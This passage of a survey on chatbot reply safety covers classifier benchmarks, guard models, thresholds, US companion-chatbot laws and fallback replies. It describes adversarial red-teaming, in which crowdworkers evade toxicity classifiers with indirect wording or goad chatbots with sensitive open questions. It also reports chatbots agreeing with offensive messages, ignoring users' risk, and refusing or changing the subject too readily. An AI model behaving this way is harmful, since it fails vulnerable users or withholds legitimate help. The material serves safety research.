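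Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, caught only 6.3% of the unsafe replies when given only the reply. The figure is low partly because the researchers had already used a similar tool to discard obviously toxic replies. When also given the preceding message, it caught 62.3% but flagged 45% of the safe replies, which is barely better than guessing. A classifier trained on DiaSafety caught 85.8% of the unsafe replies and flagged 14% of the safe ones.

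Context mattered much more for some kinds of questionable reply than for others. Without the user's message, the classifier's F1 score (which combines the share of cases found with the share of flags that are correct) fell from 85.2 to 63.0 for replies that offend the user. For medical advice, it fell only from 94.5 to 90.9. Medical advice is easy to recognize from its wording, and it counts as questionable because a general chatbot is giving it.

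Sun and colleagues also had chatbots write ten replies to each message in the validation and test sets, and used their classifiers to count the unsafe ones. These are the percentages for one version of each chatbot.

| | BlenderBot (medium) | Plato-2 (large) | DialoGPT (medium) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offends the user | 4.5 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Ignores risk | 9.2 | 10.9 | 43.9 |
| Gives medical advice | 14.7 | 45.7 | 32.6 |
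| Agrees with toxicity | 45.0 | 14.8 | 32.0 |
| Biased opinion | 5.4 | 18.4 | 34.2 |
| Unsafe even without context | 3.7 | 18.3 | 6.5 |

These rates are much higher than in ordinary conversation because the researchers chose messages likely to provoke bad replies. The classifiers' errors also affect the rates. Even so, DialoGPT's results show that checking replies in isolation can be misleading. Only 6.5% of its replies were unsafe in themselves, but it ignored a risk to the user in 43.9% of its replies to messages involving such a risk. Larger versions of the chatbots were no safer overall.

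BlenderBot was the safest of the three overall but by far the most likely to agree with a toxic message. Sun and colleagues suspect that its empathy training caused this agreement.

### Agreeing with offensive statements

Baheti and colleagues built a dataset called ToxiChat to study this habit. They took 2,000 Reddit threads, had DialoGPT and GPT-3 add a reply to each, and asked five crowdworkers per thread to mark which comments were offensive and, for each comment, which earlier ones it agreed with.

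Reddit users agreed with the comment in 42% of replies to offensive comments, compared with 13% of replies to safe ones. The researchers suggest that users tend to stay out of offensive threads unless they share the sentiment. A model trained on Reddit learns from these replies. Both DialoGPT and GPT-3 were almost twice as likely to produce an agreeing reply to an offensive comment as to a safe one.

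The researchers then had people judge chatbots' replies to 250 threads that ended with an offensive comment. One chatbot was a version of DialoGPT that the researchers had trained further on inoffensive replies that took no side.

| Chatbot | Agrees | Disagrees | Offensive reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 21.2% | 7.2% | 26.0% |
| BlenderBot | 26.0% | 14.4% | 13.6% |
| DialoGPT, retrained | 17.2% | 8.4% | 18.4% |

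BlenderBot again gave the fewest offensive replies. It also took a side more often than the others, with the highest rates of both agreement and disagreement. When it agreed, it frequently opened with phrases such as "I know right?"

Removing offensive language from the training data can make a chatbot agree more often. In a separate test scored by classifiers, training DialoGPT only on safe replies cut its offensive replies from 29.6% to 16.0% but raised its agreement rate from 13.8% to 18.4%. When the training replies also had to be neutral, the agreement rate fell to 9.0%.

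Word lists catch few offensive replies. DialoGPT's developers had removed threads with offensive phrases from its training data. Only 3.35% of its offensive replies in ToxiChat contained a term from a list of 378 "bad" words and phrases. A profanity filter like the one in the socialbot Alana would presumably miss nearly all the offensive replies that contained no listed term.

All of these chatbots are at least five years old, so their rates are a poor guide to those of chatbots in 2026. Ignored risk is still a problem, however. In October 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk," partly because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026).

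### Where operators draw the line

Whether a reply is acceptable also depends on the product. The table gives one plausible set of rules for three imaginary chatbots.

| Reply | Family voice assistant | Adult role-play app | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A swear word in a joke | Remove | Send | Send if the user swears too |
| An explicit sexual scene | Remove | Send | Remove |
| A threat from a fictional villain | Remove if frightening | Send | Send within a story |
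| An opinion on a presidential candidate | Remove | Send if in character | Remove, but describe the candidate's policies |
| Encouragement of suicide | Remove | Remove | Remove |

Which replies count as questionable depends on the product. Anyone in the room can hear a voice assistant, so its operator has to consider the youngest likely listener. People who open a role-play app have asked for fiction, which may centre on cruelty or sex. A general assistant may help both a child with homework and a novelist with a murder scene, so its rules depend more on context than those of the other two.

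An operator could use the same safety classifier in all three products and set different thresholds for each category, since no single threshold is correct for every product. Removing the villain's threat is a false positive in the role-play app but correct in the kitchen product.

Whether a reply counts as questionable can also depend on the chatbot's purpose. Sun and colleagues count medical advice as unsafe only when it comes from a general chatbot, so the same advice could be acceptable from one developed for medicine.

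### Avoiding topics altogether

Some operators go further and keep their chatbots away from entire subjects, as RubyStar's developers tried to do with politics.

It is easier to recognize that a reply is about medicine than to decide whether its advice is sound. Banning a whole topic also catches harmful replies that a safety classifier would miss. When Sun and colleagues replaced an existing safety classifier with a medical-topic detector for the medical part of DiaSafety, the share of all unsafe replies caught rose from 58.3% to 75.3%. Any opinion on politics or religion is likely to upset some users, and the same researchers treat avoiding such opinions as a basic requirement of a safe chatbot.

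In the medical experiment, the share of safe replies that passed fell from 74.5% to 50.6%. About 27% of safe replies are medical, so the topic detector must have rejected at least nine in ten of the medical ones. It flagged replies like "Maybe you should see a doctor."

Changing the subject can also do harm. DiaSafety's annotation instructions list "totally ignoring" a user's extremely negative state of mind as a way of harming the user. By that standard, a chatbot that responded to every mention of suicide with a question about films would be harmful.

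Baheti and colleagues say that GPT-3 and BlenderBot follow a related practice of not replying when a detector flags the user's message as offensive. They object because the detectors often flag harmless messages. For some uses, they would prefer a chatbot that keeps talking but avoids agreeing with offensive messages, and they hope future chatbots will be able to argue back without being toxic.

A narrower rule can let a chatbot discuss a topic without giving opinions on it. The chatbot could explain what a political candidate proposes, for example, but not say whom it prefers. That seems a better default for politics than silence. Suicide requires a more specific rule because the user may need help, and the law has begun to prescribe what a chatbot must do in that case.

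### What the law requires of companion chatbots

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025), enacted in October 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, and stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. A family's smart speaker may therefore fall outside the law, but a role-play app probably does not, and general assistants have no blanket exemption.

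To let a companion chatbot talk to users of any age, an operator must have a protocol for "preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content." The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a hotline. The operator must publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made.

Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation." The law firm ZwillGen takes this to mean that simple keyword filtering will not be enough. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

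The rule on sexual content is narrower. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from "producing visual material of sexually explicit conduct" and from "directly stating that the minor should engage in sexually explicit conduct." This wording appears to allow a written sexual scene that does not urge the minor to do anything.

In the same year, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). It would have banned offering children any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of sexually explicit interactions. The bill would have made operators answerable for what their chatbots might do, whereas SB 243 requires a protocol and reasonable measures.

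In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It is named for Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, as Lecher reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). OpenAI supported the bill.

The new law removes SB 243's separate duties toward minors and replaces them with a much longer set, most of which applies from July 1, 2027. The text published by CalMatters (2026) requires "reasonable measures" against 14 kinds of behavior toward users under 18, including these:

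| Subject | What the operator must try to prevent |
|---|---|
| Self-harm and drugs | Encouraging a child to "engage in self-harm, suicidal ideation, consumption of narcotics or alcohol, or disordered eating" |
| Violence | Encouraging a child to "cause physical or severe emotional harm to others" |
| Sexual content | "Engaging in obscene matter or sexual abuse material with a child user" |
| Medical advice | "Attempting to diagnose or treat the child user's physical, mental, or behavioral health" (with an exception for regulated medical devices) |
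| Romance | "Expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child" |
| Posing as a person | "Claiming that the companion chatbot is sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human" |
| Isolation | "Discouraging the child from sharing health or safety concerns" with a suitable adult |

Other items concern flattery and pressure to keep talking. The law explicitly permits age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

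An operator that does not determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone. This gives adult role-play apps a strong reason to check ages.

New York went further in some respects. On October 28, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that bars 12 categories of unsafe features for minors and takes effect on January 1, 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Operators must verify ages, and violations can bring a civil penalty of up to $25,000 (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026).

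The New York State Senate bill covers outputs that "are, describe, or facilitate sexually explicit conduct." Because it includes descriptions, it covers written scenes, which SB 243 seems to leave out. Another clause covers outputs that "optimize user engagement" in ways that override the chatbot's safety guardrails. In effect, a high engagement score could not legally justify an unsafe reply.

Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that, at the end of November 2026, no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them. The House of Representatives passed a package of online child safety measures in June, but differences with the Senate left its future unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee later advanced four proposals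 that address chatbots and addictive design. Several senators had called the House package "toothless," according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

Individual senators have introduced narrower bills. One from July would prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or interacting romantically with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026).

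### The dispute over content rules

Advocates of regulation argue that companies cannot be trusted to police themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says companies can quietly abandon voluntary safeguards and have strong incentives to put engagement first. It wants Congress to impose a duty of care, which would require companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors. Common Sense Media backed the New York bill, saying it was time to "stop tech companies from using our children as guinea pigs," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Advocates can also point to lobbying by technology companies, which have tried to shape state rules so that some of their main products are exempt, as McQue reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026).

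Critics mostly object that the rules are too broad. In *CCIA Comments on NY S 9051 A 10379*, written for a technology trade association, Sepe (2026) called the New York bill's definitions vague and subjective and warned that they would discourage useful services for young people. Sepe wanted the rules to cover children under 13 instead of everyone under 18, to avoid restricting teenagers' access to information. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State complained that the bill would cover homework tools and voice assistants. That objection concerned an earlier draft, which regulated "advanced chatbots," whereas the later text refers to AI companions.

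The complaint about vagueness is partly justified. Suppose the user whose dog died is 14. The best candidate in the first example was "I'm so sorry. What was her name?", but a cautious lawyer might ask whether "I'm so sorry" claims a capacity for emotion, which Adam's Law tells operators to prevent. New York's list includes outputs framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions or emotional appeals," according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. Most people would read the reply as ordinary politeness, and a court probably would too. But an operator facing penalties may prefer to remove it, and the teenager would then get a colder reply.

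The objection is weaker against rules on self-harm and explicit sexual content, which state more clearly what they forbid. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from a technology policy think tank, advises against content restrictions and favors parental controls and targeted safeguards. But it also recommends that policymakers address children's conversations with chatbots about suicide.

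## How classifiers detect questionable replies

Four kinds of detector look for questionable content, and they differ mainly in how much of the conversation they take into account.

| Method | Input | Output | Training data | Typical error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | The reply | Match or no match | None | Misses harmful sentences made of ordinary words | Almost none |
| Single-message classifier | The reply | Probability that it is offensive | Labeled comments | Misses replies that are harmful only in context | One pass through a small model |
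| Multi-turn classifier | The reply and the last few messages | Probability that the reply is offensive | Labeled conversations | Misses harms unlike those in its training data | Slightly more, because the input is longer |
| Guard model | The conversation, often with a written policy | A verdict or a set of scores | General text, then labeled conversations | Applies a policy that does not suit the product | One pass through a large model, sometimes with written reasoning |

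Precision is the share of flagged replies that are questionable. Recall is the share of questionable replies that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable replies that it flags. Many papers report only F1, which combines precision and recall and can be high even when the false-positive rate is also high.

### Word lists

A word-list filter removes any reply that contains a listed obscenity or slur. It needs no training, and anyone can see why it rejected a reply. But most offensive messages from people contain no listed word, as with DialoGPT's replies. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages, with no filter to evade, and only 18.2% contained a word from a common list of obscenities.

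Chatbots can produce unsafe replies even when they are prevented from using the words on a list. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) gave BlenderBot messages from Reddit and compared its replies with and without a list of words it could not generate. A safety classifier flagged 10.0% of replies without a list, 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with another.

Lists also remove harmless replies. Dog breeders use "bitch" as the ordinary word for a female dog, and a list cannot distinguish that use from an insult.

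### Single-message classifiers

A single-message classifier uses a message's whole wording to estimate the probability that it is offensive. Dinan and colleagues built one from BERT, a Google language model, by adding a layer that turns BERT's representation of a message into that probability. They trained it on Wikipedia Toxic Comments, a collection of comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. About one comment in ten is offensive.

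On comments outside its training data, the classifier had a precision of 85.3% and a recall of 81.5%. It did worse on chat, where people insult each other differently than they do in arguments over encyclopedia articles. In a test with 100 offensive messages from crowdworkers and 900 safe ones, it caught 59 of the offensive messages and wrongly flagged 16 of the safe ones.

### Build it, Break it, Fix it

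Dinan and colleagues improved the classifier with a procedure borrowed from software security. They asked people to find offensive messages that the classifier rated as safe, trained a new version on those messages, and repeated the process.

The crowdworkers were to count a message as offensive if it was unsuitable for a friendly chat with a stranger they had just met online. They could earn up to five points, with two attempts at each. They averaged 4.56 points against the original classifier, 2.56 against the second version and 1.6 against the third.

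People trying to get past the classifier stopped swearing and wrote more indirectly. Of 100 messages from the first round, 23 contained a negation and 19 used figurative language such as "snakes hiding in the grass." Of 100 messages from workers who had no classifier to get past, 12 contained a negation and 11 used figurative language.

Each round produced 1,000 messages. For comparison, the researchers trained another classifier on 3,000 offensive messages from workers who were not trying to fool a classifier. The table gives F1 scores for offensive messages.

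| Training data | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 |
| Wikipedia and ordinary messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Wikipedia and adversarial messages | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The Wikipedia classifier's zero is by design, because the adversarial messages are the ones it missed. Adding adversarial data to the Wikipedia training data made the classifier much harder to fool and better at spotting ordinary offensive messages, but somewhat worse on Wikipedia comments. In the chat test described above, it caught 92 of the 100 offensive messages, up from 59, but wrongly flagged 34 safe ones, up from 16. The classifier trained on ordinary messages caught 86 and wrongly flagged 11, so an operator whose users rarely try to provoke the chatbot might reasonably prefer it.

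### Multi-turn classifiers

To collect replies that are harmful only in context, Dinan and colleagues ran another round in which they showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to continue it offensively. The workers' average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89, although they faced the strongest classifier so far. One worker replied to a gas station employee, "i need to follow my dream to not work in a gas station."

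The researchers then trained classifiers on 3,000 such replies, with and without the preceding conversation. Adding the conversation raised BERT's F1 from 56.8 to 60.5 when the conversation and reply were joined as one text, and from 59.0 to 66.4 in a version that marked where the reply began. For fastText, a simpler classifier that averages the meanings of individual words, context reduced F1 from 37.1 to 23.6. Averaging mixes the reply's words with those of earlier messages, so the classifier cannot separate insults in the reply from insults in the conversation before it.

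### Bot-Adversarial Dialogue

People wrote all of those offensive messages, but a filter has to classify what a chatbot writes. Xu and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to goad chatbots into saying something unsafe. The workers labeled each reply safe or unsafe during 14-turn conversations, and three other annotators checked the labels.

The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. Annotators marked about 40% of the messages as offensive. About a third of those came from the bots and the rest from the crowdworkers, who often began by swearing at the chatbot. Existing classifiers caught that easily. The bots gave unsafe replies more often after the researchers suggested that crowdworkers ask open questions about sensitive topics instead.

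Xu and colleagues compared classifiers trained with and without the new data. The scores are again F1 for offensive messages.

| Classifier | Wikipedia comments | Adversarial messages from people | Bot-Adversarial Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues' multi-turn classifier | 81.2 | 51.4 | 48.3 |
| New classifier, same safety data | 84.8 | 85.9 | 60.7 |
| With the new data, reply only | 83.3 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
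| With the new data, reply and context | 83.3 | 83.9 | 80.8 |

The classifier in the second row starts from a better model, and Xu and colleagues attribute its gain to training on Reddit conversations before the safety data. But it still scored only 60.7 on conversations with bots. The new data raised the score by 17.6 points, and context added another 2.5.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the adversarial nature of the data mattered most. Their comparison does not fully establish this, because the new training data also came from the same kinds of chatbots as the test data, so ordinary conversations with those bots might have helped too.

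Giving classifiers more context stopped improving performance at about four messages, counting the reply itself. Extra context hurt a classifier trained on single messages, which scored 76.6 when it received only the reply but 66.5 when it also received the three messages before it.

The new classifier may also have produced fewer false positives. In ordinary conversations, a chatbot using it changed the subject in 0.3% of its replies, compared with 2.6% for one of Xu and colleagues' classifiers trained without the new data, though some of those changes may have been justified. The new classifier still missed some questionable replies, such as BlenderBot's "I live in the U.S. and I hate it here" when a user asked whether it had a least favorite country.

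### How many people would object

People can disagree about whether a reply is offensive, so Xu and colleagues had annotators guess what share of the population would find it unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or more than half.

Annotators used this scale to rate unfiltered BlenderBot replies to messages from the adversarial conversations. They considered 55.0% of the replies acceptable and thought that 18.3% would bother fewer than one person in ten, 14.4% a larger minority, and 12.2% a majority. A filter would have to reject 45% of these replies to remove everything that somebody might object to, but only about 12% to remove what most people would object to.

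Annotators often disagreed about which messages were offensive. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 for whether a message was offensive or safe, and 0.41 for the type of offense. Xu and colleagues note that other studies of offensive language found similar figures.

Majority votes hide much of this disagreement. Suppose 30% of people would find a certain reply unsafe, and the majority of three randomly chosen annotators decides its label. The label will be "unsafe" about 22% of the time. A classifier trained on many such labels may learn to score replies of this kind around 0.2. But it may give the same score to a reply that everyone would condemn if they understood it, such as an insult in unfamiliar slang, and a filter with a fixed threshold would then block both or allow both.

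Xu and colleagues used only English-speaking annotators in the United States, and they acknowledge that relying on consensus may miss remarks that offend only a minority group.

### Dialect and identity

Annotators' judgments can also make a classifier unfair to people who write in a particular dialect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in that dialect or its author identified as African American. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet in the dialect offensive when they were told its dialect.

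One study tested classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets and found racial bias in all of them, according to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) traces part of the problem to the annotators' views. In one of its experiments, 641 people rated 15 posts. Across the study, more conservative annotators tended to rate African American English as more toxic.

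Training can reduce a classifier's bias against African American English. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) describes a classifier trained to detect abuse while suppressing the signals that identify the dialect. The paper reports substantially fewer false positives on African American English and little loss of accuracy elsewhere.

Researchers still find this problem. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model, and found that its average scores for African American English were 1.8 times as high as for Standard American English for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate". Ghimire argues that the threshold turns these biased scores into unequal treatment. If a harmless remark scores 0.20 in one dialect and 0.36 in the other, a threshold of 0.3 removes only the second version. Replacing human annotators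 with language models does not solve this, since classifiers trained on labels from GPT-4 and Llama 3 also have a higher false-positive rate on African American English.

Most of this research concerns social media posts. In a chatbot, the bias would affect replies written in the user's dialect. It could also affect other replies if the classifier takes the user's messages as context.

Mentions of identity can cause similar mistakes. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) used general-purpose language models as moderators. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both flagged a writer's statement that coming out to their parents was hard but freeing. OLMo 2 7B rarely makes that kind of error, but it accepted "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools." Hu does not break down the results by dialect, so the benchmark cannot show whether current detectors still penalize African American English.

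### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to judge conversations against a safety policy. *Defensive M2S* (2026) credits Llama Guard (2023), whose policy had six categories, with pioneering the approach. Some guards, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take the policy as part of their input, so an operator can change the rules by editing the policy text. Others, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, learn a fixed policy in training.

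A classifier's policy can affect its results more than its skill does. In *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 28% of the material as unsafe, while OpenAI's moderation model flagged 2% and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%. About 90% of Llama Guard's flags fell into one category, "Specialized Advice," which covers medical, legal and financial advice. Giving advice is often part of a therapist's job, though the same category might be useful in a general chatbot.

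A guard given a new policy will not necessarily follow it. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three guards a policy written for companion chatbots, with categories such as manipulation and control. F1 rose from 48.2 to 58.5 for gpt-oss-safeguard, but it fell from 56.1 to 43.7 for Qwen3Guard and from 35.4 to 26.4 for Llama Guard 3.

General-purpose models can be sensitive to prompt details that should not matter. Hu asked several of them to answer A for "flag" or B for "do not flag". Swapping the two letters raised OLMo's false-positive rate on a set of moral judgments from 3% to 73%.

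Two recent studies allow a comparison of guards on conversations. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) introduce a guard from the company Reflection that scores each message on 14 categories of harm. They tested it on 4,338 replies from AI assistants, 1,040 of them harmful. Liao and colleagues tested guards, including CompanionGuard, which they had trained for the purpose, on 857 excerpts from simulated conversations with companion chatbots. The percentages below are taken or calculated from the published scores and counts.

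| Guard | Test | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | Assistants | 84% | 95% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Assistants | 78% | 71% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | Assistants | 90% | 50% | 1.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Assistants | 68% | 68% | 10.1% |
| CompanionGuard | Companions | 81% | 74% | 27% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, companion policy | Companions | 80% | 46% | 19% |
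| Qwen3Guard 8B, own policy | Companions | 69% | 47% | 33% |

Qwen3Guard sorts messages into safe, controversial and unsafe. Its strict mode rejects the controversial ones and its loose mode accepts them.

Iris and CompanionGuard each did best on their makers' own test. This is unsurprising because Iris was trained on the policy its test applies, while Qwen3Guard used a different one, and CompanionGuard was trained on conversations produced in the same way as its test. CompanionGuard's F1 was 77.5 on its own test but 59.3 on AICompanionBench, a separate dataset of real companion conversations.

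Companion conversations are harder to classify partly because of how Liao and colleagues chose the examples. One language model played a user who pushed the chatbot toward a particular harm, and another, Claude Sonnet 5, identified the first unsafe reply. The safe examples end just one reply earlier, when the conversation may already have been going wrong. When Claude Sonnet 5 served as the guard, it matched the labels derived from its own earlier judgments only 72% of the time, so some of the apparent false positives may be debatable.

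Even so, classifiers seem to be weak at detecting harms within a relationship. Of the seven-turn conversations in which a chatbot said something unsafe, 84% became unsafe only after its first reply. With the companion policy, Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 did not correctly identify any cases of disregard, control, manipulation or infidelity. CompanionGuard did well on control and infidelity but had an F1 of only 24 on disregard. GPT-5.6 Luna, a larger general-purpose model, caught 94% of the unsafe replies but also flagged 73% of the safe ones.

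Guards also need more computation than the earlier classifiers. Xu and colleagues' larger classifier has 622 million parameters, whereas Iris uses 3.2 billion for each token. A guard that reasons before giving its verdict needs even more computation. At its highest setting, gpt-oss-safeguard wrote an average of 1,758 tokens per item and needed three times as much computation as Iris. The delay may be tolerable when reviewing logs, which is what Iris is for, but a user waiting for a reply would notice it. One version of Qwen3Guard checks a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it flags a reply only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial, so a single odd token doesn't stop the message. This version's F1 is about two points lower on average.

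### Moving the threshold

Most safety classifiers score how harmful a message is, so a lower threshold makes the filter stricter, unlike in the opening example. A stricter filter misses fewer harmful replies (false negatives) but flags more harmless ones (false positives). Plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives a curve for each detector. A fair comparison uses the same false-positive rate for all of them. Ovalle and colleagues report how many of the harmful replies in their test each detector caught at two false-positive rates.

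| Detector | Caught at 5% false positives | Caught at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 66.3% | 78.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 48.3% | 87.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 35.4% | 67.4% |

The results for gpt-oss-safeguard and the general-purpose model GLM change sharply because both reason to a verdict and then give it a score near 0 or 1. A reply flagged by mistake therefore often scores as high as a harmful one, and a threshold high enough to exclude the mistakes also lets many harmful replies through. Iris's scores are more evenly graded, so the operator can adjust the threshold more finely.

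As with contradiction detectors, most flags may be false even at a 5% false-positive rate, because most replies are acceptable. If 100 of 10,000 replies were harmful and Iris performed as it did in the test, it would catch 93 of them and wrongly flag 495 others. Only 16% of its flags would be correct, compared with 84% in the test, where about a quarter of the replies were harmful. Allowing a 10% false-positive rate would catch about four more harmful replies but remove another 495 acceptable ones. *ExpGuard* (2026), a paper on guards for specialized fields, therefore also reports recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Its model caught 86.2% at that rate, though in users' prompts, not chatbots' replies.

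Whether a trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Hu expresses this as an average cost per message:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the share of messages that are harmful, FA is the false-positive rate, Miss is the share of harmful messages that the detector misses, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false positive. In Hu's tests, Llama Guard 3 had a false-positive rate of 4.8% and missed 34.5% of harmful items. WildGuard had a false-positive rate of 13.1% and missed 10.9%, though some of its training data overlapped with the tests. If 1% of messages are harmful, WildGuard is the better choice only when a miss is at least 35 times as bad as a false positive, which is plausibly true for encouragement to suicide but probably not for a mild swear word.

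This is a good reason to set a separate threshold for each category, which detectors such as Iris allow. Xu and colleagues set the thresholds of a sensitive-topic classifier at 0.7 for sexual content and dating and 0.55 for everything else. They chose these values by checking how many sensitive conversations the classifier caught and how often it interrupted ordinary ones.

False-positive rates in live use may also differ from those in tests, so Ovalle and colleagues advise operators to choose thresholds using a labeled sample of their own conversations.

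## What replaces a rejected reply and what wrong rejections cost

When a filter rejects a reply, the user is still waiting for an answer. Suppose the user's message is again "My dog died last night." The operator has five main ways to replace the rejected reply.

| Replacement | What the user might read | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next candidate | "That must be so hard" | There may be no other candidate that passes |
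| New sample | "Oh no. Had she been ill?" | The user waits longer, and the filter gets another chance to miss a bad reply |
| Rewrite | The original reply without its worst sentence | The filter has to check the new version too |
| Canned reply | "I'm not sure what to say" | It fits almost any message, but rarely fits one well |
| Change of subject | "How about we talk about Cheetos?" | It ignores what the user said |

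### Trying again

The quickest replacement for a rejected reply is the next candidate, because it already exists. A chatbot that writes one reply at a time has to sample a new one, which adds little work on average. If 1% of replies are unsafe, and the filter rejects 90% of those and 5% of the safe ones, about 94% of replies pass and the chatbot writes an average of 1.06 replies per message.

Retrying is riskier when most of the possible replies are bad. Suppose a user is trying to provoke the chatbot, and 90% of what it might say is unsafe. The same filter lets an unsafe reply through 9% of the time with a single attempt and 16% with one retry. If the chatbot keeps sampling until a reply passes, it sends an unsafe one 49% of the time, because the filter can miss an unsafe reply on each attempt. Rho and Lee saw a similar effect when they increased the number of candidates. Operators therefore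 need a limit on retries and a fallback reply to send when the chatbot reaches it.

Editing a rejected reply can save the good part. If the chatbot wrote, "I'm so sorry. What was her name? You should have taken her to a vet," deleting the last sentence would leave a kind response. But deletion can do harm, for example by removing the warning from medical advice. A language model can rewrite the whole reply instead, though this may take as long as sampling a new one, and the result may be no safer.

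### Canned replies and changes of subject

Xu and colleagues tried two fixed replacements with BlenderBot. One was a canned reply, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say ..." The other changed the subject by asking, "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and suggesting a random topic from a list of 1,087 that the researchers considered safe.

If the safety classifier flags either the user's message or the chatbot's own reply, the chatbot sends a canned reply or changes the subject. The researchers mostly used the change of subject, which raters found more engaging than the canned reply. The replacement becomes part of the conversation history, so the chatbot can continue with the new topic if the user accepts it.

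Changing the subject works reasonably well against provocation. In one test, a user said they went to the park to steal things when people weren't looking. The unfiltered BlenderBot answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun," while the filtered version suggested talking about Cheetos.

Changing the subject works less well when the user may be unhappy. One training example begins with the message "I hate everyone. Acceptable?", and the new reply suggests talking about Party City. The writer may have been joking, but a lonely user could write the same thing. Xu and colleagues say they did not focus on how a chatbot should respond when someone expresses an intention to self-harm.

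A replacement can acknowledge the user before moving on. *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, by Paranjape, See and colleagues, describes this approach in Chirpy Cardinal, a Stanford socialbot that reached the finals of the 2019 Alexa Prize competition. Its canned reply was "Sorry, I'm not sure how to answer that," which the team thought made users feel ignored. Where possible, they replaced it with a reply from a language model trained on empathetic conversations. They discarded any generated replies that asked a question or gave advice, and had another part of the program add a new topic.

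The model that generated replies was usually the slowest part of the system, and its output went unused whenever another part of the program supplied the reply. Conversations that relied more on either kind of fallback received lower ratings. The fallbacks may not have caused the lower ratings, because Chirpy Cardinal used them only when it had no better reply.

### Answering an offensive user

Chirpy Cardinal also replaced its normal reply when the user's message was offensive. This differs from rejecting one of the chatbot's own candidates, but the operator must still decide what the chatbot says instead.

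The socialbot checked each message against a list of offensive phrases and apologized if the message was more critical than offensive. In a sample dialogue, a user says "you are not very smart," and the socialbot replies, "I know you feel frustrated. I'm always trying to get better." It then asks which musical instrument the user would be.

Paranjape and colleagues compared eight responses to offensive messages. The table gives the percentage of users who made another offensive remark in the same conversation.

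| Response | Without the user's name | With the user's name |
|---|---|---|
| Ask why the user said it | 52.0% | 63.8% |
| Politely avoid the subject | 55.4% | 39.1% |
| Avoid it and suggest a new topic | 58.3% | 34.6% |
| Confront the user, then suggest a new topic | 56.7% | Not tested |
| Empathize, then suggest a new topic | 46.1% | Not tested |

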